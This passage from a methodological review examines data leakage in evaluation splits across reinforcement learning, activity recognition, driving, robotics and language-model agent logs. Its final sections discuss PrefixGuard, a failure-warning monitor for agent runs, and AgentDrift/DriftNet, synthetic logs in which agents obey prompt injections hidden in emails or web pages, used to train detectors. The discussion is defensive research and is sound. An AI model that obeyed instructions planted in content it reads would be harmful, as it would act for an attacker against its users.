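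In their main example, an agent at the start of a small maze sees a green or purple signal that tells it which of two goals at the far end is correct. The correct goal gives a reward of 1, the wrong one a penalty of 1, and each step a penalty of 0.1. The signal disappears after the first step. Once the agent has learned to take an upper route after green and a lower route after purple, it no longer needs to remember the signal, because its location reveals what the signal was. Along its usual routes, the agent always receives a reward of 1 at the green goal. If someone placed it there regardless of the signal, the reward could be 1 or −1.

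Suau and colleagues tested this by adding ice that pushes the agent from one route to the other. They compared two standard learning algorithms. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) learns only from what the current policy does, while a deep Q-network (DQN) also learns from stored experience of earlier policies. The PPO agents' scores on the icy maze rose at first and then fell as the agents settled on their routes, though their scores on the original maze stayed high. DQN agents with 100,000 stored experiences did well on both mazes, but those with only the latest 10,000 also got worse on the icy one. Replacing 20% of the PPO agents' actions with random ones prevented the decline in the icy maze but not in another maze, where the agent had to fetch a key before going to a door.

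New seeds of the original maze would not have revealed the problem, because the agent would have followed its usual routes. The ice led it to places it could have reached in the original maze but no longer visited. These mazes are deliberately tiny, and Suau and colleagues leave open how common policy confounding is in realistic settings.

Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, found a related weakness in larger simulations, where agents control the joints of a walking body. In their relay evaluation, one agent starts an episode and another takes over partway through. They trained ten agents with each algorithm. For each agent, they recorded 200 episodes and took five states from each of the 100 with the highest returns. All the other agents then had to continue from those states for a set time without falling. The agent that produced a state could nearly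 always continue from it, so it was possible to recover from these states.

The table shows how often agents fell after taking over from other agents trained with the same algorithm. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is an algorithm that rewards an agent for varying its actions.

| Simulated body | SAC, continuing its own episode | SAC, taking over | PPO, continuing its own episode | PPO, taking over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
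| Humanoid | 0.9% | 38.0% | 3.9% | 81.6% |
| Two-legged walker | 0.8% | 26.9% | 0.0% | 70.1% |
| One-legged hopper | 0.4% | 32.6% | 0.9% | 56.5% |
| Four-legged "ant" | 0.6% | 2.7% | 1.0% | 3.5% |

These agents had trained on the same body under the same physics and differed only in their random seeds. Yet each held its upper body differently, and the states they visited hardly overlapped. An ordinary test samples more of an agent's own states, like the elk split by position, while relay evaluation is closer to holding out whole animals. The four-legged body has low failure rates because it is hard to tip over.

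Whether the failures matter depends on the intended use. A robot that always starts from rest and works alone may never be in a posture that another controller left it in. Lan and colleagues have in mind cases such as a self-driving system that takes over from a human mid-journey. They reduced SAC's failure rate to less than a third in most settings by sometimes starting training episodes from states in the agent's earlier runs. Like the large store of experience in the maze, these restarts train the agent on situations that its current policy no longer reaches.

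### Random levels or controlled changes?

In their Procgen paper, Cobbe and colleagues argue that randomly generated levels force agents to learn robust policies. Procgen varies the layout, the graphics, and where and when objects appear, so an agent that copes with only a narrow range of situations will score badly. Random levels also vary many things at once, including combinations that no researcher would have thought to test.

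Kirk and colleagues object that an evaluator who controls only the seed can choose little beyond the number of training levels. The score shows that an agent fails on some new levels, but not which kind of change caused the failure. They prefer environments in which researchers can also set individual factors.

One of their examples has two factors, friction and gravity. In training, friction varies between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, or gravity varies between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. The evaluator can then choose among several kinds of test:

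| Friction | Gravity | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | Nothing beyond the exact value (interpolation) |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | The combination, though each value lies within its training range |
| 1.1 | 1.5 | Both values (extrapolation) |

An agent may pass the first test but fail the second because it never trained with low friction and low gravity together. In Roberts and colleagues' terms, evaluators can block by predictor space if they control the environment's factors, but only by structure if all they can do is generate new seeds.

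The CoinRun result supports Kirk and colleagues. Agents could do well on new levels without having learned to seek the coin, and researchers discovered this only when they changed the program to move it. But controlled tests cover only the factors that someone has thought of, and researchers had to suspect that the coin's position mattered before they would move it. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers set chosen factors and let a program fill in the details at random. MiniHack, a toolkit for building dungeon games, already worked this way, and *C-Procgen* (2023) adds controllable contexts to Procgen.

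### Language models in environments they have not trained in

Procgen agents were trained from scratch, but language models have already learned a good deal about shops, kitchens and search engines before reinforcement learning begins, which changes where they fail. In recent experiments, they transferred well to new tasks in a familiar environment but much less well to new environments.

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of the language model Qwen2.5 in five text environments. In one experiment they divided each environment's tasks into easy and hard ones. Training the larger model only on the easy tasks of WebShop, a simulated online shop, raised its score on the hard ones from 17.4% to 77.5%.

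Holding out types of task within an environment is a stricter test. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) uses ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. An agent trained with reinforcement learning on four types of chore then attempted two types it had not practised, completing 58.1% of tasks that involved cooling an object and 36.0% of those that involved fetching two objects. Prompting without this training gave 42.8% and 21.2%. Training the agent to learn across repeated attempts raised the scores of 58.1% and 36.0% by about 23 and 14 percentage points.

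Xi and colleagues' main experiment held out whole environments. They trained a model in one environment and tested it in all five. The results for the 7-billion-parameter model were as follows:

| Training environment | Change in that environment (points) | Average change in the other four (points) |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine) | +14.9 | +5.9 |
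| TextCraft (making items as in Minecraft) | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI (moving around a grid) | +21.8 | −3.2 |

On average, the model gained 41.5 points in its training environment and 3.4 points in others, about a twelfth as much. For the smaller model, the averages were 50.7 and 3.3. Testing only on new tasks from the training environment would not have shown most of this difference.

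The averages hide large differences between pairs of environments. Training on SearchQA raised the larger model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1, and Xi and colleagues note that both environments require good search queries. Training on BabyAI instead lowered the score from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues conclude that the model had come to depend on the list. The list would then be another regularity that all training episodes share, like the position of the coin. But the smaller model's WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4 after training with the same lists, so the lists cannot be the whole explanation.

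An "unseen environment" can mean a new environment within the training benchmark or a different benchmark altogether, and success rates on the two can differ widely. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on ALFWorld. The model completed 66.7% of tasks in unseen ALFWorld environments but only 5.7% on WebShop. When the model also learned to predict how the environment would respond to its actions, the rates rose to 76.3% and 10.8%.

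Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, also object that much of the evidence that reinforcement learning generalizes comes from tasks similar to those used in training. In their preliminary experiments, scores in held-out environments fell as scores in the training environment rose. This result is less encouraging than that of Xi and colleagues, but the two designs differ. Liu and colleagues needed a model that had some success in every environment, so they first gave it practice or demonstrations in the environments where it almost never succeeded. Some of the held-out environments were therefore excluded only from the last stage of training, so the falling scores partly measure forgetting.

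The results of Liu and colleagues also bear on how to measure the distance between environments, because similarity of text was not a good guide to transfer. SciWorld, a simulated laboratory, involves much the same kind of object handling as ALFWorld. Yet agents did better in SciWorld after training on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, than after training on ALFWorld. Transfer went along with how much information the agent has to process at each step of training and how hard the training tasks are to plan. With only four environments, this pattern could easily be accidental. Liu and colleagues have firmer evidence for the role of information, because adding irrelevant details to what the agent sees during training improved its results in other environments.

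Transfer can be much broader when the skill is more general. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that predicts how an environment will respond to an agent's actions. Reinforcement learning on data from a computer terminal alone improved its predictions by 14.2 points for the terminal, 11.5 for software engineering, 11.8 for web search and 5.0 for calls to external tools. The average gain across the last three was about two-thirds of the gain for the terminal. The gains appeared within the first ten training steps, so some of them may come from learning what a good prediction looks like in any environment. The result also does not show that an agent's decisions would transfer as well, because the model was predicting responses rather than choosing actions.

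The experiments by Xi, Liu and their colleagues used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models of late 2026, and usually trained them in one environment at a time. Developers now train models in hundreds or thousands of environments. In *Agent-World* (2026), increasing the number of training environments from 0 to 1,978 raised the average score on four test domains from 18.4% to 38.5%, with smaller gains per added environment after the first 500. Researchers have begun to hold out environments for testing, as they held out levels in CoinRun.

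In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built 400 programs that each generate one kind of reasoning problem, such as sorting a list or solving a Sudoku. They set 50 aside at random for testing and found that training on more of the others consistently improved results on those 50. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) holds out 30 of 200 environments from training in every experiment. It also keeps the total number of training samples at 7,680, regardless of how many environments a run uses.

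If environments are held out at random, the score on them is an unbiased estimate of the score on the whole collection, as long as researchers do not repeatedly tune their methods on them. But one team built all 400 of Zeng and colleagues' environments to the same principles, including automatic checking of every answer. The 50 held-out environments share those features with the rest, just as every CoinRun level had the coin in the same position. Zeng and colleagues therefore also tested on six outside benchmarks in mathematics, programming and logic. Training a model on all 400 environments raised its average score on these benchmarks by 3.37 points, while continuing its earlier training with more than three times the computing power raised it by 0.49 points.

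## Wearable sensors, driving and robots: overlapping moments and places

Recordings of people, streets and kitchens cost far more to collect than new game levels cost to make, so researchers cut each recording into many short pieces and use them as separate examples. Pieces of the same recording may contain the same measurements, and separate recordings may show the same street or kitchen.

### Overlapping windows

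A phone or wristband measures acceleration many times a second, and an activity-recognition system uses these measurements to infer whether the wearer is walking, cycling or climbing stairs. It usually classifies short stretches of the recording, called windows. San-Segundo and colleagues (2018) used three-second windows with a two-second overlap. *Too Good To Be True* (Tello, Degeler and Lazovik, 2023) lists their study among 18 that cut recordings into windows and then split the windows at random.

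With these settings, a new window starts every second. A window covering seconds 10 to 13 shares two-thirds of its measurements with each neighboring window. In general, if windows of length L start every s seconds, each shares (L − s)/L of its measurements with the next.

Suppose an analyst shuffles the windows into ten folds and tests on one fold at a time. Each second of a test window also appears in two other windows, each of which has a 90% chance of being in the training set. For about 97% of test windows, the training set therefore contains every measurement, spread across neighbouring windows. These neighbours usually have the same label too, because people rarely change activity within a few seconds. The analyst could remove the shared measurements by splitting the recording at one point and dropping the windows that cross the split, which leaves a small buffer, but the same person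 would still be in both sets.

*Subject Cross Validation in Human Activity Recognition* (Dehghani, Glatard and Shihab, 2019) compared random folds with holding out one person at a time, using recordings of 17 people doing 33 fitness exercises. Performance was measured by the F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases detected. For the two best classifiers, k-nearest neighbours and decision trees, holding out whole people lowered the score by about 10% on average when windows did not overlap, and by 16% when they overlapped, with a new window starting every 0.2 seconds.

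Two weaker classifiers scored about the same under both splits when the windows did not overlap. They summarise each activity by averages over all its training windows, so a near-copy of the test window probably affects them little. The k-nearest-neighbours method labels a window by its most similar training examples, so near-copies help it a great deal.

Overlapping windows raised the scores of the two best classifiers by about 10% under random folds, but not when Dehghani and colleagues held out whole people. *A Quantitative Comparison of Overlapping and Non-Overlapping Sliding Windows* (Dehghani, Sarbishei and colleagues, 2019) found the same after adding a second dataset with 94 people. These results contradicted many researchers' belief that overlap improves recognition. Under random folds, the two best classifiers also appeared to improve as windows got longer, because the step stayed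 at 0.2 seconds and longer windows therefore overlapped more. With whole people held out, the same classifiers got worse as windows lengthened.

A model may score lower on new people because the training set no longer contains the test measurements, or because people move differently. Tello and colleagues criticise earlier authors for mentioning only the differences between people. One of their own experiments rules out that explanation because it used motion and door sensors in a single home. Each window contained 30 sensor events and shared 29 of them with the next. Holding out whole days instead of random windows lowered the average accuracy across activities from 92.9% to 60.1%, though some of this drop may reflect differences between days. On two wearable datasets, holding out whole people lowered accuracy from 90.9% to 85.5% on one and from 97.6% to 85.5% on the other.

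Closeness in time does not always matter this much. *fNIRSAtlas* (2026), a benchmark for brain measurements made with near-infrared light, compares splitting each person's trials into training and test sets at random with splitting them into consecutive blocks. Using blocks lowered mean accuracy only from 59.9% to 58.6%, mostly because of four tasks, and barely changed the ranking of models.

Holding out participants also requires identifying them correctly. *IMU-Bench* (2026) reports that one dataset included the same participant twice, as number 46 in the training set and number 48 in the test set. Every model recognised this participant's activities best, with accuracies of 88% to 100%, compared with 38% to 88% for the other five test participants.

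A watch that learns from its wearer will later make predictions for that same wearer, so testing on a new person is not always right. *Take it Personally* (2026), a study of emotion detection from pulse signals, therefore also splits each person's data by whole days. It trains on the wearer's earlier days, on other people's data, or on both, and tests on the wearer's later days.

### The same streets on different days

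Driving datasets usually keep each recorded drive entirely in the training set or the test set. This prevents a parked car from appearing in the same position in both sets, which is what researchers need when they test vehicle detection. But the cars that collect the data drive around small areas, so a drive in the test set may follow the same street as a training drive from another day.

Lilja, Fu and colleagues (2023) examined the effect on online mapping in *Localization Is All You Evaluate*. An online mapping system predicts lane lines, road edges and crossings from current sensor data, without a stored map. The researchers redrew the splits of two datasets so that the training and test sets covered different streets in the same cities. The table gives results for MapTRv2, one of the best mapping systems at the time, on a scale from 0 to 100.

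| | nuScenes | Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Area covered | about 5 km² | 17 km² |
| Test frames within 5 m of a training frame, original split | 85.5% | 41.9% |
| The same, geographic split | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| MapTRv2 score, original split | 72.7 | 65.3 |
| MapTRv2 score, geographic split | 26.2 | 55.2 |

Holding out whole cities or districts lowered the scores further, to 21.4 and 45.5. Most of the loss on nuScenes therefore already appeared when the test used new streets in cities from the training set.

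The two splits have different test streets, so harder streets could explain part of the drop. Lilja and colleagues tried to prevent this by giving each set a similar mix of neighbourhoods and, on nuScenes, of weather and times of day. They also have more direct evidence of memorisation. When they trained MapTRv2 on four times as many frames from the same nuScenes drives, its score rose by up to 24.9 points under the original split and by at most 0.7 under the geographic one. The extra frames were near-copies, like overlapping windows, and they helped much only when the test set contained the same places.

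### Two models on the same scenes

A planner decides where the car should go, so it might depend less on remembered streets than a mapping system does. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) tested this on NAVSIMv1, a benchmark built from recorded drives in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. The planner receives sensor data from one moment and plans the next four seconds. A simulation scores the plan from 0 to 100 for safety, progress and comfort, and a plan that leaves the road scores zero.

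In the original split, 89.6% of test scenes lie within 4 m of a training scene. Poh and colleagues assigned whole regions of each city to training, validation or test, which reduced the overlap to 0.2%. They trained four planners on each split. DiffusionDrive uses cameras and lidar (a laser scanner), while Latent TransFuser (LTF) and DrivoR use only cameras. Ego-MLP's only input is the car's own motion, so it cannot recognise a place.

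They then compared each pair of models, both with each model on its own test set and with the two on the same 7,941 scenes, which neither had trained on. The table shows how many points a planner gained or lost by training on the geographic split.

| Planner | Own test sets | Same scenes | Same scenes, where an original training drive had passed | Same scenes, elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | −2.1 | −6.1 | −6.9 | −0.7 |
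| LTF | −0.3 | −3.8 | −5.0 | +2.8 |
| DrivoR | −1.4 | −3.4 | −4.0 | −0.3 |
| Ego-MLP | +2.3 | −1.5 | −1.6 | −0.8 |

Ego-MLP did better on the geographic test set than on the original one, so the new test set was probably somewhat easier, which hid part of the loss. The small effect in the first column therefore probably understates how much familiar streets matter. Differences in difficulty between regions can make leakage look smaller as well as larger.

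Scoring both models on the same scenes removes this problem but leaves another, because the two training sets contain different mixes of cities. Ego-MLP's loss of 1.5 points roughly indicates how much the mix matters for a planner that cannot recognise places. The last two columns are a better check, and they show that nearly all of the loss occurred where a training drive of the original split had passed within 5 m in the same direction. The pattern held within Singapore, Boston and Pittsburgh, although for DrivoR in Boston the difference was too small to be clear. Las Vegas had only 41 scenes without such a drive, too few for a comparison. LTF's gain of 2.8 points in the last column came from about ten drives by one vehicle in Singapore.

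Most of the loss came from scenes in which DiffusionDrive scored zero. The share of these scenes rose from 5.4% to 10.6%, while the average score on the rest fell only from 92.5 to 91.1. Leaving the road by more than half a metre was the largest single cause.

The planners' maps show that they had memorized places from training. DiffusionDrive and LTF also predict a map of their surroundings, about 65% of which is hidden from the cameras. After training on the original split, DiffusionDrive predicted hidden road almost as well as visible road, with overlaps with the true road of 0.65 and 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1. After training on the geographic split, the overlaps were 0.48 for hidden road and 0.54 for visible road. Training the planners without the mapping task did not remove the gap in driving scores. Training on a place also raised DiffusionDrive's score almost as much as training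 on the exact scene. The version trained on the original split had an advantage of about 7 points on scenes that only it had trained on, and 6.9 points on new scenes at places in its training data.

Poh and colleagues also trained another planner, SparseDrive, on nuScenes with the geographic split of Lilja and colleagues. Its mapping score fell by 59%, its average distance from the human driver's path grew from 0.61 to 0.76 m, and its collision rate rose from 0.08% to 0.79%. The increase in collisions is less informative than the NAVSIM results because the two rates come from different test scenes. SparseDrive's object detection score also fell, from 0.418 to 0.328, even though most cars and pedestrians would not be in the same place on another day. Something other than remembered roads, such as harder test scenes, may therefore have contributed to the collisions.

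### Do the rankings change?

The four NAVSIM planners ranked in the same order on both splits, but the gaps between their scores changed. On the shared scenes, DiffusionDrive's lead over LTF shrank from 6.4 to 4.2 points, and DrivoR's lead over DiffusionDrive grew from 5.7 to 8.3. A new method's two-point lead over an old one on the original split may therefore come only from better memorization of streets.

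The ranking of mapping systems in the study by Lilja and colleagues also stayed largely the same, but some conclusions about how to build them changed. Earlier work had found that training MapTRv2 to estimate depth raised its nuScenes score from 56.6 to 59.8. Depth estimation alone gave no significant gain on the geographic split.

Rankings changed more in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (Platte, Thomanek and colleagues, 2026), which studied phones that find their position underground from small distortions of the Earth's magnetic field. The researchers trained thousands of models on recordings from two mines. Random splits overstated performance on new phones by 0.14 and on new people by 0.41. The kind of input that ranked best under a random split was not reliably best under these harder tests.

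### A disagreement about Pittsburgh

Three months before the study by Poh and colleagues, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) concluded in *Driving on Memory* that planners probably do not get their scores by memorising locations. When they removed Pittsburgh from DrivoR's training data, its score on Pittsburgh scenes from NAVSIMv2, a later version of the benchmark, rose from 39.0 to 42.7. When they removed two towns from the training data for Bench2Drive, a driving-simulator benchmark, the score in those towns barely changed, from 61.0 to 61.2.

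Poh and colleagues repeated the Pittsburgh test with DiffusionDrive and LTF on the recorded scenes of NAVSIMv1. Both lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one point in the other cities, while Ego-MLP lost 3.3 in Pittsburgh. On the recorded scenes of NAVSIMv2, the losses in Pittsburgh were 19 and 16 points.

The studies used different planners. The NAVSIMv2 score of Löwens and colleagues also includes artificial images from positions off the recorded path, where remembering the streets may help less. Chance may also play a part, since their Pittsburgh test started from only 174 recorded scenes. Nobody has yet run DrivoR without Pittsburgh on the recorded scenes alone, which would show whether the planner or the benchmark explains the difference.

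In their main experiment, Löwens and colleagues replaced DrivoR's camera images with stored impressions from earlier drives past the same spot, so the planner had information about the road but not the current traffic. It scored 91.1 on NAVSIMv1, compared with 93.7 with cameras and 72.9 with neither. A planner can therefore do well on NAVSIMv1 almost without reacting to other road users. A geographic split cannot fix this weakness, because on a new street the planner could get the same information about the road from its cameras. On Bench2Drive, which has longer routes and more demanding traffic, the planner completed 9.5% of routes with stored impressions and 30.5% with cameras.

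A taxi company that serves one district and has recorded all its streets may reasonably test on those streets on later days. The original NAVSIM score better reflects performance in that situation than in a new city.

### Robots in familiar kitchens

Robot researchers often divide their data by episode, which keeps neighbouring video frames in the same set. *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* (2026) uses 442 episodes in which a person controlled a robot arm remotely. The researchers reserved 44 episodes for testing what their models had learned to represent, and balanced the split by task, object and layout. This split prevents leakage between frames, but the test episodes still contain objects and layouts seen in training.

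In *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) warn that a robot that succeeds in new episodes with the same kitchen, objects and camera may still fail under other conditions. If the mug is always to the left of the sink, the robot can succeed by reaching for that spot, much as the CoinRun agents succeeded by running right. Repeated instructions allow a similar shortcut, because the robot can link a familiar sentence to a familiar movement.

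Researchers can hold out these features separately. *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) describes tests in which every instruction follows a sentence pattern absent from training. *WorldOracle* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict the results of a robot's actions, keeps the same four tasks but changes the colour and size of fruit, the containers, the tablecloths and the lighting. A model that passes can handle those changes, but possibly only in the familiar tasks.

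Holding out a whole environment, as the robot benchmark CALVIN does, changes many features at once. This is closer to taking a robot to a new home, but, as with new game levels, the cause of a failure stays unclear. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) narrows down the possible causes by holding out a scene only if the robot has practised the same type of task, such as putting something in a basket, in another scene. A failure therefore cannot be due to an unfamiliar type of task. The split holds out 7 of 24 scenes in one benchmark and 6 of 18 in another.

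The number of environments can also overstate their variety. *RoboCasa365* (2026) combines 50 floor plans with 50 styles of furnishing to make 2,500 simulated training kitchens, which vary much less than 2,500 unrelated kitchens would. Only ten target kitchens are used, which share no fixtures, appliances or textures with the training kitchens, and these ten are the blocks for a claim about new kitchens.

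Test data from many real laboratories is hard to get. *RoGSW4RLD* (2026) reserves for testing all 1,026 episodes from two laboratories in DROID, a collection of robot recordings from many institutions. This tests transfer to other rooms and other people's working habits, but two laboratories are too few to show how much results vary between laboratories.

Researchers could measure how much a robot gains from knowing a kitchen by copying Poh and colleagues' same-scene comparison. They would train one robot on episodes from that kitchen and another on the same number of episodes from elsewhere, then test both on the same new tasks in that kitchen. Comparing one robot's results in a familiar and an unfamiliar kitchen would take less work, but the results might differ because one room is more cluttered.

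## Language-model agents: new runs or new tasks

Another run of a language-model agent takes only computing time, but a new task needs someone to write it and a reliable way to check the result. Evaluators therefore run a small number of tasks many times, with many models. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses logs from four benchmarks, covering 17 agent programs and 39 models, to train a monitor that warns when a run is about to fail.

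| Benchmark | Runs | Tasks | Runs per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (using websites) | 6,047 | 812 | 7 |
| tau2-bench (customer service) | 10,832 | 392 | 28 |
| SkillsBench (varied tasks with written skills) | 10,951 | 89 | 123 |
| TerminalBench (working at a command line) | 34,397 | 89 | 386 |

When runs are split at random, a TerminalBench run in the test set has hundreds of runs of the same task in the training set, so a classifier can learn to recognise the task, as with the two Django tasks in the first section. Runs also cluster by model, and these clusters overlap with the task clusters because many models attempt the same tasks.

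### A gain that vanished with the shared tasks

Zhao's study of failure prediction shows how much this can change a result. GRADE represents a run as a graph with a link from one step to a later one that uses the same file, database record or other resource. Zhao tested whether these links help predict failure once the size of the run is known. The baseline was a logistic regression on the numbers of steps, tool calls, decisions and agents. The fuller model added four summaries of the links, such as links per step and the length of the longest chain.

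Zhao measured ROC-AUC (also called AUROC), on which random guessing scores 0.5, using five-fold cross-validation repeated with five random seeds. Run-level folds assign each run separately, while task-level folds keep all runs of a task in the same fold. The table shows how much the links added to the baseline's ROC-AUC. Its last column gives the uncertainty of the run-level gain, which Zhao estimated by resampling whole tasks.

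| Logs | Runs | Tasks | Gain, run-level folds | Gain, task-level folds | 95% interval, tasks resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tau-bench | 660 | 165 | +0.046 | +0.028 | −0.005 to +0.100 |
| SWE-agent | 600 | 35 | +0.085 | −0.011 | too few tasks with a success |
| SWE-Gym | 376 | 376 | +0.142 | no separate test | +0.084 to +0.217 |
| OpenHands | 600 | 574 | −0.004 | 0.000 | −0.015 to +0.004 |
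| tau2-bench | 278 | 278 | −0.015 | no separate test | −0.028 to −0.003 |
| Web navigation | 600 | 203 | −0.009 | −0.014 | −0.024 to +0.005 |

SWE-agent has the fewest tasks and lost its whole gain. Of its 600 runs, 540 failed, and all 60 successes came from five of the 35 tasks. If those five tasks had the average number of runs, about 17 each, a predictor using only whether a run belonged to one of the five would have a ROC-AUC of about 0.98. Zhao's fuller model reached 0.713, so it was far from identifying the tasks reliably. But a slight difference between the links in those five tasks and the links in the others could produce a gain of 0.085, and that difference would be useless for new tasks.

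However, the loss of 0.011 is weak evidence that the links are worthless. With five folds and five tasks that have any success, a test fold contains one such task on average, so the fold's score depends largely on how that task happens to compare with the others. Zhao concludes that the gain is not established.

In tau-bench, four models made 165 runs each, and about 60% of the gain remained. For each test run, the training folds contain two or three runs of the same task, compared with about 13 or more in SWE-agent, so there was less to learn about each task.

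SWE-Gym and tau2-bench have one run per task, so any split of their runs keeps the test tasks out of training. Grouping by task can change the score only by changing which runs land in which fold. Zhao therefore doesn't count an unchanged gain in these logs as a passed test. Runs in SWE-Gym can still share a software project. All 188 failures come from two of the 11 projects, so a classifier could correctly predict success for every run from the other nine just by recognising the project. Zhao tried to hold out whole projects, but three of the five test folds then contained only successes, which left ROC-AUC undefined for those folds.

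The SWE-Gym gain had another weakness. It fell from 0.142 to −0.006 when Zhao added the logarithm and the reciprocal of the number of steps to the baseline. The links had mostly encoded the run's length in a form that a linear model of the raw counts could not use. A clean split can't reveal this kind of mistake, because run length also predicts failure in new tasks.

### What resampling tasks adds

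Grouping the folds by task corrects the average score, but the error bars also have to reflect the small number of tasks. Zhao calculated the intervals in the table by drawing tasks at random with replacement, taking all the runs of each one, and recalculating the gain from the existing predictions. The spread over 2,000 repetitions shows how much the gain depends on which tasks the benchmark contains.

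For tau-bench, the resulting interval includes zero. Repeating the cross-validation with new seeds gives a much narrower interval because it only reshuffles the same 165 tasks. Against a more flexible baseline, the tau-bench gain was 0.047, with an interval over seeds of 0.037 to 0.057. That interval shows how much the gain depends on the choice of folds, but a reader could easily mistake it for the uncertainty about new tasks.

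Resampling does not remove leakage, though. The intervals in the table use predictions from run-level folds, so they are centred on a gain that shared tasks may have inflated. A claim about new tasks requires both resampling and task-level folds. With task-level folds and the two extra functions of run length, the interval for tau-bench was −0.022 to +0.084.

Zhao also held out whole collections of logs, training on five and testing on the sixth. Run size alone scored 0.436 on tau-bench and 0.359 on SWE-Gym, both worse than guessing, because the relation between size and failure differed in the other collections. Adding the links raised the scores to 0.553 and 0.590.

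But the training data still included coding tasks from SWE-agent and OpenHands, which are similar to those in SWE-Gym. This overlap affected a comparison between the real graphs and counterfeit ones, which keep the number of earlier steps each step depends on but change which ones. The real graphs had their largest lead over the counterfeits on SWE-Gym, but they did worse than the counterfeits once Zhao removed the other coding logs from training.

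### Should test tasks appear in training?

Huang and colleagues deliberately put every test task in the training set too. They use 70% of the runs for training and 10% each for calibration, validation and testing. This split suits a company that runs the same jobs every night, like the 50 maintenance jobs in the first section. If one job often stalls at a login page, the monitor's training data should include those stalls, and a test on unfamiliar jobs would understate how useful the monitor is.

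The alarm threshold also depends on new runs resembling old ones. Huang and colleagues take the highest risk score in each successful calibration run and set the threshold so that about 90% of these scores lie below it. The chance of a false alarm in a future successful run is then at most 10%, averaged over possible calibration sets, provided that the calibration runs and the future run are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. New runs of the same jobs may well meet that condition, but runs of a harder job might not. Even with shared tasks, false-alarm rates on tau2-bench averaged 10.8% to 13.1%, depending on how far ahead the monitor had to look.

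The monitor ranked risky moments better than every baseline in all 24 combinations of benchmark and warning horizon. Huang and colleagues did not test it on unseen tasks, and the shared tasks make it hard to tell where its advantage comes from. The strongest baseline receives only each tool's name and a status code, while PrefixGuard receives a fuller text record of each step. In control experiments, Huang and colleagues traced the advantage to that fuller record, which describes what the agent is doing but can also reveal the task.

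To predict failure within the next three steps, a monitor has to detect when a run is about to end, so the task's failure rate isn't enough. That rate alone could predict eventual failure fairly well, but the baselines don't include a predictor that uses only that rate, so we can't tell how well.

### The block that neither split held out

Sharing tasks between training and test sets matters less if the tasks have little to do with the answer. In *AgentDrift*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) created 12,536 artificial logs from 250 task templates to train detectors of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in an email, web page or other content the agent reads. In 5,536 logs, the agent obeys the attacker. The others are ordinary runs, runs in which the agent resists the attack, and runs with harmless content that looks suspicious.

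The main split is stratified, so the training, validation and test sets have the same proportions of each kind of log and each of five domains, such as email and banking. This ensures that each kind of attack has enough test cases. Every template appears in all three sets, but the shared templates probably help little in predicting whether an attack succeeded, because 248 of the 250 occur in all four categories of log. So in the first section's model, the variance between tasks is probably small.

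The variance between "worlds" is not. Each log has a world, which is a fictional user with an employer and contacts. In each domain, six programs wrote the logs, one for each kind of log. Three of the six kinds are successful attacks. The programs were all supposed to use the same list of worlds, but in four domains some of them started before the list was ready and made their own. As a result, most worlds in those domains occur in only one kind of log.

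Pinjari and Saint-Germain measured the size of the problem with a lookup table that predicts, for each test log, the most common category among training logs from the same world. It classified 86.1% of test logs correctly, compared with 55.8% for always giving the more common answer. Its accuracy was 93% to 98% in the four affected domains, but only 47.7% in email, where all the programs had used the same worlds.

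*DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) used a task-disjoint split of the same logs, in which no template occurs in more than one set. This is the better test for a security team that cannot know what tasks users will give an agent, because a detector can't score well by memorizing templates. The lookup table was still right 86.9% of the time, because the training and test sets shared the same worlds.

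The two papers' main results can't be used to compare the splits, because they come from very different detectors. On the stratified split, a simple detector that uses six numbers, such as how often the agent contacts an unknown address, had an F1 score of 0.647. On the task-disjoint split, DriftNet, a neural network that reads every step, had a score of 0.983. Only the simple detector has results on both splits. After retraining, it scored slightly higher on the task-disjoint split, at 0.678, so there is no sign that shared templates had inflated its earlier score. However, its six numbers reveal little about the task, so this result is almost no evidence about a detector that reads the text.

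DriftNet could have used the worlds as a cue, because the text it reads contains names and addresses. Pinjari and Saint-Germain argue that this cannot explain how it found the exact step where the attack entered in 98.7% of attacked logs, because in their view the world does not determine that step. But in four domains the world often reveals which of the three kinds of attack the log contains, and each kind nearly always enters at the same step. Guessing step 3 for attacks that take over the rest of the run, and step 2 for the other two kinds, is right for 95% of the attacks in the collection.

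The email logs are better evidence that DriftNet learned more than to recognize worlds. The lookup table fails on these logs, but DriftNet detected 98.7% of the attacks, with false alarms on 0.5% of the other logs. It may still have learned patterns specific to the single language model that wrote all the logs. For example, 28.9% of the planted instructions name an address at the same invented company, and neither split removes this pattern. Pinjari and Saint-Germain recommend masking the repeated addresses and either holding out whole worlds or replacing names with placeholders.

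### New tasks with a few labelled runs

A predictor may also face a new task for which it already has a few finished runs. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) tested this case with a predictor called Precog-RM. They held out a third of the tasks in each of three benchmarks and trained the predictor on the rest. For each held-out task, Precog-RM averages its internal representations of that task's labelled successful runs, and separately those of its failed runs, then classifies a new run by which average is closer.

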